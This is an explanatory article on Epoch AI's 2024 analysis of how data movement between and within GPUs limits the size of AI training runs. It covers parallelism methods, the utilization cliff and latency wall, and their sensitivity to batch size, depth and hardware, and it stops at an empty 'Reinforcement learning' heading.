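# Data-movement limits to AI training runs: Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and its use in compute governance

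## What the paper asks and how training is split across chips

Developers train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips work on one shared calculation, so they must constantly exchange intermediate results, and each chip must also fetch numbers from its own memory before it can do arithmetic on them. This data movement takes up a larger share of training time as the cluster grows. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, published in November 2024, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph tried to calculate how large a cluster can get before adding more chips is no longer worthwhile.

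The paper examines how large a training run can be, within a fixed time and with current technology, before data movement wastes much of the hardware or makes the run impossible. It also examines what could raise that limit, and by how much. It measures the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and usually sets the time limit at three months.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's best guess is that efficiency starts to drop at about 2×10^28 FLOP. Beyond this "utilization cliff", utilization (the share of a chip's possible arithmetic that the run uses) falls substantially. They put a "latency wall" at about 2×10^31 FLOP, beyond which no number of chips could finish a run in time. For comparison, the companion article, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, put the largest known run of 2024 at around 5×10^25 FLOP. Erdil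 and Schneider-Joseph think better interconnect (the links and switches that carry data between chips) might raise these limits by two orders of magnitude at most. Going further would require changes to the models and to how developers train them.

These results are theoretical, because a direct test would need millions of GPUs. The authors wrote a simulator that takes the size of a run, infers a plausible model shape, and searches through ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that finishes in time. Their simplifications are mostly optimistic. For example, the simulated GPUs never fail. Real runs should therefore do no better than the simulated ones, provided the assumptions about how models grow are right.

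The paper makes no policy proposal, but it does have a link to the policy world. In the acknowledgements, Schneider-Joseph says that some of the work took place during the Astra Fellowship, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and thanks a mentor, Lennart Heim, who is known for research on governing AI through computing hardware.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged mostly as matrices in a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. In the forward pass, the chips multiply that list by the matrices of each layer in turn to predict the next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the prediction error to calculate the gradient, which shows in which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The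 chips average the gradient over a batch of tokens and then update all the parameters at once, which completes one gradient step. Each step starts from the parameters updated in the previous step, so the steps must happen one after another.

Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is a convenient example because *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) gives most of its settings. Its full batch size was 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that size, its 3.5 trillion training tokens amount to roughly 830,000 gradient steps.

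On the forward pass, each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter (a multiply-accumulate), or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP, because each matrix multiplication on the forward pass requires two on the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's inputs and one for the gradient of its parameters. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

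How should a developer with a fixed budget choose between a bigger model and more text? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their own test case, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a model four times its size that had used the same compute. The ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, became known as the Chinchilla rule. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

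6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP

for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. The formula fits Falcon-180B well: it predicts 3.9×10^24 FLOP, and the published figure of 43,500 petaflop-days works out at 3.8×10^24. By the same formula, a run at the utilization cliff would produce a model of about 13 trillion parameters (Epoch AI says around 15 trillion).

The rule has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. Other work suggests the ratio varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio, and *Skaling* (2026) found that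 it falls as compute grows, to between 20 and 40 when extrapolated to 2×10^25 FLOP. The utilization cliff is at a thousand times more compute than that, so nobody has measured the ratio anywhere near it.

Developers also often deliberately train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Llama 3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At a fixed number of FLOP, going from 20 to 1,900 tokens per parameter makes the model about ten times smaller and the text about ten times longer. The smaller matrices leave less work to divide among chips, and at the same batch size training takes about ten times as many steps. The paper's Chinchilla assumption therefore makes training look easier to spread across chips than it is under some current practice.

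### Four ways to divide the work

Falcon-180B was too large to fit on one chip. Each copy's parameters, gradients and optimizer records (running averages that guide each update) took up 3,600 gigabytes, and each A100 GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. The team combined three methods to split the work across 4,096 of these GPUs.

**Data parallelism** divides the batch among groups of GPUs. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the tokens. The groups must sum their gradients before the parameters can be updated, so this exchange happens once per gradient step. It is large because it includes one number for every parameter. Falcon-180B was trained with 64 copies of the model.

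**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model's layers into stages that run on different GPUs. Falcon-180B had 80 layers in 8 stages, and each stage passed its output for every token to the next. This moves little data, but it can leave GPUs idle. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be busy at any moment, and each GPU would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With 32 microbatches and a simple schedule, the idle share drops to 7/39, or about 18%. More complex schedules can eliminate idle time, but they also need many microbatches, so each one must be small.

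**Tensor parallelism** gives each GPU a slice of every matrix in its layers. Each GPU computes only a partial result, so the GPUs have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications. They communicate less often under the other methods. Falcon-180B used 8-way tensor parallelism, which brings the total to 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for the traffic each method creates, and the table applies these formulas to Falcon's published settings. N is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layers, and d is the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents one token (14,848 for Falcon). A "word" here is one number.

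| Method | Degree | Words moved per gradient step | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 64 | 2N × (64 − 1) | 2.3×10^13 |
| Pipeline | 8 | 2bd × (8 − 1) | 8.7×10^11 |
| Tensor | 8 | 4Lbd × (8 − 1) | 1.4×10^14 |

Eight-way tensor parallelism moves about 160 times as much data as eight-way pipelining. At two bytes per word, tensor parallelism moves about 68 gigabytes per GPU per step. Falcon's links between nodes (servers holding several chips, here eight) carried 50 gigabits per second per GPU. Moving the data over those links would have taken about 11 seconds, while the arithmetic for a whole step takes around 3.5 seconds at the A100's peak speed. NVIDIA's NVLink connections inside a node are nearly fifty times faster, so they move the same data in about a quarter of a second. This is why Almazrouei and colleagues kept tensor parallelism within the node, and why they describe a degree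 of 8 as the usual maximum.

Engineers combine methods because this moves less data than extending the simplest one. If the Falcon team had somehow used data parallelism alone, with 4,096 copies, the traffic would have been 2N × 4,095, or 1.5×10^15 words per step, about nine times what the three methods move together. Each method's traffic grows with its own degree, whereas the number of GPUs is the product of all the degrees. For large clusters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the way to use 16 times as many GPUs on the same model and batch with the least traffic is to double the data and pipeline degrees and quadruple the tensor degree. Tensor traffic grows only with the square root of its degree once engineers slice the matrices both ways. Total traffic then doubles, whereas with data parallelism alone it would rise sixteenfold. Even with this combination, the GPUs must move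 twice as much data for each unit of arithmetic, because the total amount of arithmetic stays the same.

**Expert parallelism** works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so every such layer requires sending tokens to their experts and returning the results, on both the forward and the backward pass.

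The paper's model assumes that each token goes to a single expert and that tokens are spread evenly across experts. Under these assumptions, the exchange of tokens creates modest traffic that can double as pipeline traffic. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, says that in designs like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several nodes, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. The traffic grows with the number of experts each token visits, and links between nodes have about a tenth of the bandwidth of links within a node.

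### Why small matrices leave a chip waiting

Data also has to move inside each GPU, between its main memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, the newest chip the paper models, can perform about 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. That is about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte. A calculation's arithmetic intensity is the amount of arithmetic it does per byte moved. If this is below the chip's ratio, the circuits are idle some of the time because data arrives too slowly.

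For matrix multiplication, the ratio depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two square matrices of side n takes n³ multiply-accumulates, and the chip must read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² bytes at one byte per number. The ratio is therefore n³/(3n²), or n/3, which reaches 299 when n is about 896. When n is 448, the H100 can use at most half its arithmetic capacity.

Thin matrices use the chip less efficiently, because the shortest side largely determines how much arithmetic the chip does per byte it moves. If the chip multiplies a large block of parameters by only 16 tokens at a time, it does about 16 multiply-accumulates per byte and runs at roughly 5% of its peak. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, gives the rule of thumb that an H100 using 16-bit numbers needs to process about 300 tokens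 at once for each copy of the parameters to avoid being limited by memory bandwidth.

Every method of parallelism that cuts matrices or batches into smaller pieces pushes training toward this threshold, and larger runs need more cutting. Under the Chinchilla rule, total compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the number of GPUs must too if the deadline is fixed. But the arithmetic in one layer for one batch, as Epoch AI points out, grows only roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of the work. Larger batches would help, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which adding more data to each step brings rapidly diminishing returns.

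### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link or memory can move per second. Latency is the minimum delay of a message or operation, however small it is. Suppose one of Falcon's 50-gigabit links has a latency of one microsecond, about what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting servers. Each GPU's share of the gradient exchange is about 11 gigabytes, which takes 1.8 seconds to send. Doubling the bandwidth would halve that time, and the latency is negligible. A 1,000-byte message takes only 0.16 microseconds to transmit, plus the microsecond of latency, so most of the wait would remain even with infinite bandwidth.

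The Falcon team's links had a quarter of the bandwidth of the best available at the time, but Almazrouei and colleagues report that this had only a limited effect on speed. The main bottleneck for messages between pipeline stages was the higher latency of Amazon's cloud network, especially with smaller models.

Chips also have their own latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. This hardly matters in today's runs, where a typical multiplication takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. (They estimate about 1 millisecond for Falcon-180B using a width of 12,288, but the published width of 14,848 gives about 1.4 milliseconds.) The minimum starts to matter when a run needs so many steps that each has to finish very quickly. A developer limited by bandwidth can still speed up a run by adding GPUs and links,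 though each chip will do less useful work. Once latency is the limit, adding GPUs does not make the run any faster.

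## Two limits on training runs: falling efficiency and the latency wall

Utilization falls much faster at the latency wall than past the utilization cliff. Past the cliff, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to fall roughly as the inverse cube root or inverse fourth root of the number of GPUs, depending on whether the developer divides the work in three or four ways. In the cube-root case, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization and finish the work four times as fast. At the wall, utilization is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so eight times as many would each do an eighth of the work and save no time.

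### Deriving the latency wall

In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse, each layer consists of two matrix multiplications. On the forward pass, the second multiplication uses the result of the first, and each layer uses the output of the previous one, so they all have to happen in order. The backward pass adds two more multiplications per layer that have to happen in order. It also includes two that calculate the gradients of the parameters, but these can run in parallel with the others because nothing later in the pass depends on them. A model with L layers therefore needs 4L sequential multiplications per gradient step. If each takes at least t_L seconds, however small the matrices, a step takes at least 4·L·t_L seconds.

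Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters needs 20N/b of these steps, one after another, where b is the batch size in tokens. The whole run lasts at least

4·L·t_L × 20N/b = 80·N·L·t_L / b seconds.

Setting this equal to the time allowed, t, gives the largest model that can finish (the paper's Equation 17):

N = b·t / (80·L·t_L)

The number of GPUs does not appear in the formula, which is why adding more of them makes no difference.

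The paper uses a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and a deadline of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds (400 × 9 microseconds). About 2.2 billion steps fit in three months, compared with roughly 830,000 for Falcon-180B. At 4 million tokens each, those steps process 8.8×10^15 tokens, the right amount for a model of about 440 trillion parameters. Training that model takes about 2×10^31 FLOP by the 120N² formula.

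Equation 18 gives the same limit directly as an amount of compute, measured in multiply-accumulates (2 FLOP each):

T_limit = 3/(320·E) × (b·t / (L·t_L))²

E is the sparsity factor, meaning the number of experts in each layer, and equals 1 for a dense model. The limit grows with the square of the training time, so doubling the deadline to six months would quadruple it, to about 9×10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely exceed six months, since the hardware and software could be obsolete by the end.

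### How good is the nine-microsecond figure?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the total latency at 9 microseconds. Half of this is the 4.5-microsecond minimum for a matrix multiplication on an A100. The rest allows for network communication, which they assume also takes a few microseconds. GPUs that use tensor parallelism have to combine their partial results, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can start. The estimate assumes an optimized network, such as a mesh, in which the delay doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

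Ordinary networks are slower than this. The paper cites about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one node. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a separate study of limits to growth, adds a similar figure to the 4.5-microsecond floor and gets 13.7 microseconds. It estimates about 50 microseconds for an exchange across 16 nodes, because the delay in a standard tree-shaped network grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a comparison of GPU communication software, the fastest all-reduce took 8.8 microseconds within a node and 32 microseconds between nodes, even though the message between nodes was only 128 bytes.

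Raising the latency in the formula from 9 to 32 microseconds would lower the wall about thirteenfold, to roughly 2×10^30 FLOP. The published wall therefore assumes a low-latency network, and a run on ordinary links would reach its limit earlier. Larger groups of closely linked GPUs could help by keeping more of the exchanges on fast links. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026), for example, tests all-reduce software on a system that connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, nine times as many as in the Epoch paper's node.

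*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the latency wall between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, a range that includes the paper's 2×10^31, but its inputs are very different. It assumes a batch of 60 million tokens and a nine-month run, which raise the limit, and slower communication and more multiplications per layer, which lower it. I would therefore not treat the overlap as independent confirmation of the paper's figure.

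### Deriving the utilization cliff

The cliff depends on how small a piece of work can get before a GPU starts waiting for data. Suppose each GPU multiplies a square block of parameters, d′ on a side, by b′ tokens at a time. That takes d′²·b′ multiply-accumulates. Let d′ and b′ be the smallest values at which the arithmetic still takes as long as the data movement. Dividing the whole job into pieces of this size gives the largest number of GPUs a developer can keep busy.

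Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do the cutting as follows. Each layer gets its own pipeline stage. The batch goes through in 2L microbatches, about the minimum for a schedule with no idle time. Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into blocks of d′ by d′, and data parallelism divides the microbatches until each GPU handles b′ tokens at once. For a dense model, the number of GPUs comes to

b·N / (4·L·d′²·b′).

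This number grows in proportion to N, whereas the compute for the run grows with N². With a fixed deadline, a large enough model therefore needs more GPUs than the developer can keep busy, and the cliff is where that starts. To find it, the paper sets the total output of these GPUs over the time allowed equal to the compute that the model needs. The result is Equation 13, again in multiply-accumulates:

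T_critical = 1/(960·E) × (b·C·t / (L·d′²·b′))²

T_critical is the largest run that keeps the GPUs busy, and C is the number of multiply-accumulates one GPU can do per second. The other symbols are the batch size b, the allowed time t, the number of layers L, the sparsity factor E, and the smallest workable block d′ and token count b′.

Latency puts one lower bound on the size of a piece, because the time it takes, d′²·b′/C, cannot be shorter than t_L. Substituting t_L for that time gives Equation 14:

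T_critical = 1/(960·E) × (b·t / (L·t_L))²

With the same inputs as before, this is about 3×10^30 FLOP, exactly a ninth of the latency wall. The difference comes from the pipeline schedule. To stay busy, each GPU processes 2L microbatches per step, with six multiplications per microbatch, so a step takes 12·L·t_L seconds instead of 4·L·t_L. The largest model is therefore a third of the size and takes a ninth of the compute to train.

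Bandwidth usually sets a stricter bound. For each piece of work, a GPU does 6·d′²·b′ multiply-accumulates over the forward and backward passes and receives about 8·d′·b′ words from other GPUs. Larger blocks raise the arithmetic faster than the traffic, and the two take equal time when

d′ = 4C / (3·B_net),

where B_net is the network bandwidth in words per second. Memory bandwidth determines b′. Each time a GPU processes a group of tokens, it has to read the running total of the gradient from memory and write it back, so the group must be large enough for the arithmetic to cover that time. This requires b′ = C/B_mem, where B_mem is the memory bandwidth in one direction.

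Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply these formulas to whole nodes, treating each as one large GPU, because the links between nodes are the tightest bottleneck. A node of eight H100s needs blocks about 26,400 on a side and 591 tokens at a time, which puts the cliff at about 2×10^28 FLOP. The same equations give a cluster of roughly 300,000 nodes, or 2.5 million GPUs. Each multiplication would take about 100 microseconds, more than ten times the assumed latency, so bandwidth becomes a problem well before latency does.

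### Why a faster chip can have a lower limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not write out how the cliff depends on bandwidth, but it follows from their equations. Substituting the expressions for d′ and b′ into Equation 13 gives

T_critical ∝ B_net⁴ × B_mem² / C⁴.

Doubling the network bandwidth halves d′, which makes each piece of work a quarter of the size, so four times as many GPUs can stay busy on the same model. The largest model that can be trained efficiently is then four times bigger and takes sixteen times the compute, so the compute limit grows with the fourth power of bandwidth. This holds only while the parameters are stored in ordinary chip memory and the constraint is bandwidth rather than latency.

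Arithmetic speed works in the opposite direction. A faster chip needs a larger piece of work to stay busy, and larger pieces mean fewer chips. If bandwidth does not keep up, the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in speed. The paper's figures for nodes of eight GPUs, at 16-bit precision, show how this affected successive generations of NVIDIA hardware:

| Node | Arithmetic (multiply-accumulates/s) | Network (words/s) | Memory (words/s) | d′ | b′ | Cliff from Equation 13 (FLOP) |
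|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 5.0×10^14 | 2.5×10^10 | 1.8×10^12 | 26,700 | 278 | 1×10^27 |
| A100 | 1.25×10^15 | 1.0×10^11 | 3.1×10^12 | 16,700 | 401 | 3×10^28 |
| H100 | 3.96×10^15 | 2.0×10^11 | 6.7×10^12 | 26,400 | 591 | 2×10^28 |

From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose about 3.2 times, network bandwidth 2 times and memory bandwidth 2.2 times. The relation above gives 2⁴ × 2.2² / 3.2⁴, or about 0.74, so the H100's limit is about a quarter lower than the A100's. The A100's limit was higher than the V100's mainly because its network was four times as fast.

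These high powers also magnify errors, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeatedly warn. A twofold error in the batch size, the number of layers or the latency changes the result fourfold, and the same error in d′ changes it sixteenfold. They consider their estimates accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. Comparisons between the estimates are more reliable. The A100 and H100 figures use the same batch size and depth, so their ratio depends only on the hardware. The gap between the cliff and the wall is also more reliable, because a mistake in the ratio of batch size to depth would move both limits by the same factor.

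### The simulator

The formulas rely on shortcuts, such as giving every layer its own pipeline stage. For each cluster size, the simulator instead tries every way of combining the methods of parallelism and assigning them to links within and between nodes, and keeps the fastest. It also increases the batch size with the size of the run. At 2×10^28 FLOP, for example, its rule for dense models gives a batch of about 27 million tokens. The formulas can use fixed values for batch size and depth because depth grows too, and Equation 13 depends only on the ratio of the two.

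Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimates the time for each matrix multiplication as the longest of the arithmetic time and the data-movement times at each level of the chip's memory, plus a fixed latency. It takes most hardware figures from datasheets but lowers the clock speeds to match its own tests, because GPUs slow down when they get hot. It assumes that most network traffic can happen during the arithmetic.

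The simulated cliff is the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The decline is gradual, so a different threshold would give a somewhat different figure. The simulator leaves out chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think would be hard to handle but probably manageable in a cluster of a million GPUs. It also mostly ignores network layout and assumes that GPUs have enough memory to store intermediate results without recalculating them.

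For three-month runs, the simulated limits were:

| GPU | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3×10^27 | 2×10^27 |
| A100 | 3×10^28 | 2×10^29 |
| H100 | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |

The dense results are close to those from Equation 13, which suggests that the shortcuts introduce little error. But the comparison is not an independent test, because both methods use the same hardware figures and similar assumptions about how models grow.

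Sparse models use mixture-of-experts layers, and their effect on the limit is less clear. Spreading a batch over E experts leaves each with fewer tokens, so Equation 13 divides the limit by E. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume in their simulator that a sparse model can use a batch √E times larger, and because the formula squares the batch size, the two effects cancel. The net effect then depends on details such as depth. Sparsity raised the limit about sevenfold on the A100 but lowered it slightly on the V100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say they do not know how sparsity affects the best batch size.

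The best way to divide the work also changed with the bottleneck. Tensor parallelism did well when memory bandwidth was scarce, because it can cut matrices in two directions. When network bandwidth was scarce, pipelining was best for smaller runs and tensor parallelism for larger ones. Data parallelism was best when latency was the bottleneck, because it incurs the network delay only twice per batch.

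Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used a public version of the program to estimate the largest run possible with the GTX 580, the gaming GPU on which researchers trained the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012. The limit was about 10^26 FLOP in three months at over 80% of achievable utilization, which would have taken 16 million GPUs costing around $5 billion. Some of the latency figures behind this estimate are guesses. The simulated limit for the H100 is only about 200 times higher, although the chip does 16-bit arithmetic about 600 times as fast as the GTX 580 does 32-bit arithmetic.

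### When latency takes over: the SuperPOD

NVIDIA also offers H100 nodes in a SuperPOD configuration, which has 4.5 times the standard bandwidth between nodes. This reduces the smallest workable block, given by the formula for d′, from about 26,400 on a side to 5,900. Blocks this small, together with their gradients, fit in the node's SRAM, the small and very fast memory on the chips. The GPUs then don't have to access main memory for every group of tokens, so b′ can drop from 591 to 16.

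With both changes, the bandwidth limit rises to about 10^34 FLOP. That is far above the latency wall, so latency replaces bandwidth as the constraint. By Equation 14, utilization then starts to fall at about 3×10^30 FLOP. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

The SuperPOD estimate is optimistic because it applies the faster bandwidth to the entire cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a SuperPOD as joining 32 nodes, with slower InfiniBand links between SuperPODs. When they simulated H100s with NVLink connections across a cluster of any size, utilization fell below the 80% threshold at 4×10^29 FLOP, about a seventh of the formula's figure.

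## The assumptions behind the limits, and the forecast so far

### Batch size

The estimates depend more on batch size than on any other assumption. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph start from GPT-3's batch of about 4.2 million tokens, at 3×10^23 FLOP of training compute, and assume that batch size grows with the sixth root of compute. A million times more compute then allows a batch only ten times larger.

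The sixth root comes from a 2018 model of gradient noise by McCandlish and colleagues. A batch is a sample of text, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over all text. One step with batch size b reduces the model's loss (its prediction error) by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b),

where ΔL_max is what an infinitely large batch would achieve and b_noise measures the noise. When b is far below b_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. The critical batch size is b_noise itself, where a step achieves half the maximum.

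McCandlish and colleagues found that b_noise rises as the loss falls. As a model's predictions get closer to real text, it takes more text to detect the remaining error. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore assume that critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part a perfect model would not have. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, reducible loss is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute.

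Other researchers have measured faster growth. Bi and colleagues, the team behind DeepSeek's first language model, found that batch size grows with about the cube root of compute, although they trained many of their models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI's companion article also cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found a critical batch size of 17.75 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. In the simulator, these rules give very different cliffs:

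| Batch-size rule | Growth in batch for 1,000 times more compute | Utilization cliff (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.2 times | 2×10^28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.1 times | 3×10^30 |
| Bi and colleagues | 9.6 times | 3×10^33 |

The differences are this large because a higher limit allows a bigger run, which can use a bigger batch, which raises the limit again. If batch size grew in proportion to the parameter count and depth stayed fixed, the number of steps would stop growing and there would be no limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result from Bi and colleagues' rule rather optimistic, and their own closed-form equations give a shift of about three orders of magnitude instead of five. This feedback also works in reverse. If batches stopped growing at 4 million tokens while models kept getting deeper, then by the same equations, the cliff would be at roughly 2×10^27 FLOP.

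Comparing the baseline with real runs is only a rough check, because developers may choose a batch above or below the critical size. For Falcon-180B, the baseline gives a batch of 6.4 million tokens, and the team used 4.2 million. For Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4×10^25 FLOP, it gives 9.5 million, while Meta's technical report describes a batch that grew from 4 million to 16 million during training. For GPT-4, it gives 24 million, using the simulator's assumed sparsity factor of 8, while Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 mentions speculation that the batch was 60 million. A batch 2.5 times larger than the baseline predicts would raise both limits about sixfold.

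Research from 2025 gives mixed evidence. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size of the OLMo language models starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By enlarging the batch during training, they trained a one-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer gradient steps. The levelling off fits poorly with the baseline rule, because loss keeps falling after that point. A different optimizer (the method that turns gradients into parameter updates) may also help. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, Essential AI found that at very large batch sizes, models learn more efficiently from each token with the Muon optimizer than with the standard AdamW. Both groups used models thousands of times smaller than one at the cliff.

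### Depth

To predict how many layers a larger model will have, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study:

L ≈ 3.67 × (N/10^6)^0.27

The curve explains 94.7% of the variation in those models. It predicts 96 layers for Falcon-180B, which has 80, and about 300 for a 13-trillion-parameter model at the cliff. Batch size in the baseline grows as N^(1/3), only slightly faster than depth, so the two effects nearly cancel.

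The close fit does little to show which depth is best. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the shapes of their models without testing alternatives, so the curve describes their design habits. Epoch AI calls it weak evidence for how depth will grow. If developers could keep models at 100 layers while batches grew at the baseline rate, the cliff would come at about 5×10^30 FLOP and the latency wall at about 2×10^35 FLOP, according to the paper's equations.

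Some evidence suggests that models could be shallower. Epoch AI's scaling study cites experiments that removed up to half the middle layers of trained models with little loss of performance. Halving the depth would quadruple both limits, but removing layers after training is easier than training without them. In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish and colleagues trained models of up to two billion parameters in many shapes and found that scaling-law recommendations can depend heavily on how researchers design the experiment.

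Some developers may instead be making their models more serial. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as "lightly looped". A looped model sends tokens through some of its layers more than once, which adds sequential operations without adding parameters. OpenAI's use of looping is unconfirmed, but if looping spreads, the number of layers will understate the serial work.

### Hardware

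Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated improved versions of the H100 cluster. In the table, "low latency" means every delay, inside chips and between them, is cut tenfold. "NVLink everywhere" means GPUs across the whole cluster communicate at the speed of links within a node.

| H100 cluster | Dense models: cliff (FLOP) | Sparse models: cliff (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
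| Low latency | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
| NVLink everywhere | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| NVLink everywhere and low latency | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |
| Infinite network bandwidth and low latency | 9×10^31 | 6×10^32 |

For dense models, cutting latency alone raises the cliff fivefold, and faster links alone raise it twentyfold. Doing both raises it about 2,500 times, because either change alone leaves the other bottleneck in place. This exceeds the hundredfold increase that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give as the most better interconnect might achieve. Their hundredfold figure follows from their latency formula, in which cutting latency tenfold raises the limit a hundredfold. They call the combined scenario "perhaps unrealistically" optimistic.

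Reducing latency is the harder part. A tenfold reduction would cut the total delay to 900 nanoseconds, only several times as long as a GPU takes to read its own memory. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since the V100 came out in 2017.

Bandwidth has improved faster, partly because manufacturers now put many more GPUs in each group of closely linked chips. NVIDIA's rack-sized GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs instead of eight through NVLink. The paper does not cover this system, but its formula for the cliff can be applied to a rack as if it were one large node. With identical GPUs, the cliff rises with the square of the number in each node, so going from 8 to 72 would raise it by a factor of 81.

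The newer GPUs are also faster, which removes much of this gain. By NVIDIA's specifications, each one does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If its connection to other racks stays at 400 gigabits per second, the formula gives a cliff at about 2×10^29 FLOP, ten times the figure for H100 nodes. Doubling the connection speed, as NVIDIA did for the later GB300 racks, would raise the result to about 3×10^30 FLOP, where latency also starts to matter. The formula probably overestimates the limit at this scale, as it did for the SuperPOD. Even so, the H100 baseline is probably too low for clusters built in 2025 and 2026.

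### Training without constant synchronization

Both limits assume that every GPU works on the same sequence of gradient steps. In low-communication training, separate groups of GPUs each start with a copy of the model and train it for many steps on their own data. The groups then average their parameter changes, use the result to update a shared model, and repeat the process from that model.

Synchronizing less often cuts the traffic between copies of a model. If Falcon-180B's 64 copies had synchronized every 500 steps instead of every step, their average gradient traffic would have fallen 500-fold. The much larger tensor-parallel traffic would have stayed the same, because it flows within each copy.

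The method can also reduce the number of sequential steps. If eight groups each use a full-sized batch, the run gets through its text in an eighth as many sequential steps, as it would with a batch eight times larger. Under the paper's formulas, both limits would rise 64-fold if the model learned as much from each token as it does in ordinary training. It usually learns somewhat less, because the copies diverge between synchronizations.

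Google DeepMind's first experiments with DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication training method, measured its effect on model quality in 2023. Eight groups of processors trained a 150-million-parameter model, synchronizing every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training with a batch eight times larger reached 15.30, and training that processed the same text in eight times as many sequential steps reached 14.72. DiLoCo therefore did better than large-batch training but did not fully match training with more sequential steps.

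In a 2025 follow-up on scaling laws for DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues found that, with careful tuning, the method improves faster with model size than ordinary data parallelism and works well with larger batches. They tested models of up to 10 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size of a model at the cliff. It is unknown whether many groups could train a model that large without a serious loss of quality.

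Developers could also reduce the number of steps by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI considers this an implausible way past the wall, because the same compute would improve the model less.

### Reinforcement learning

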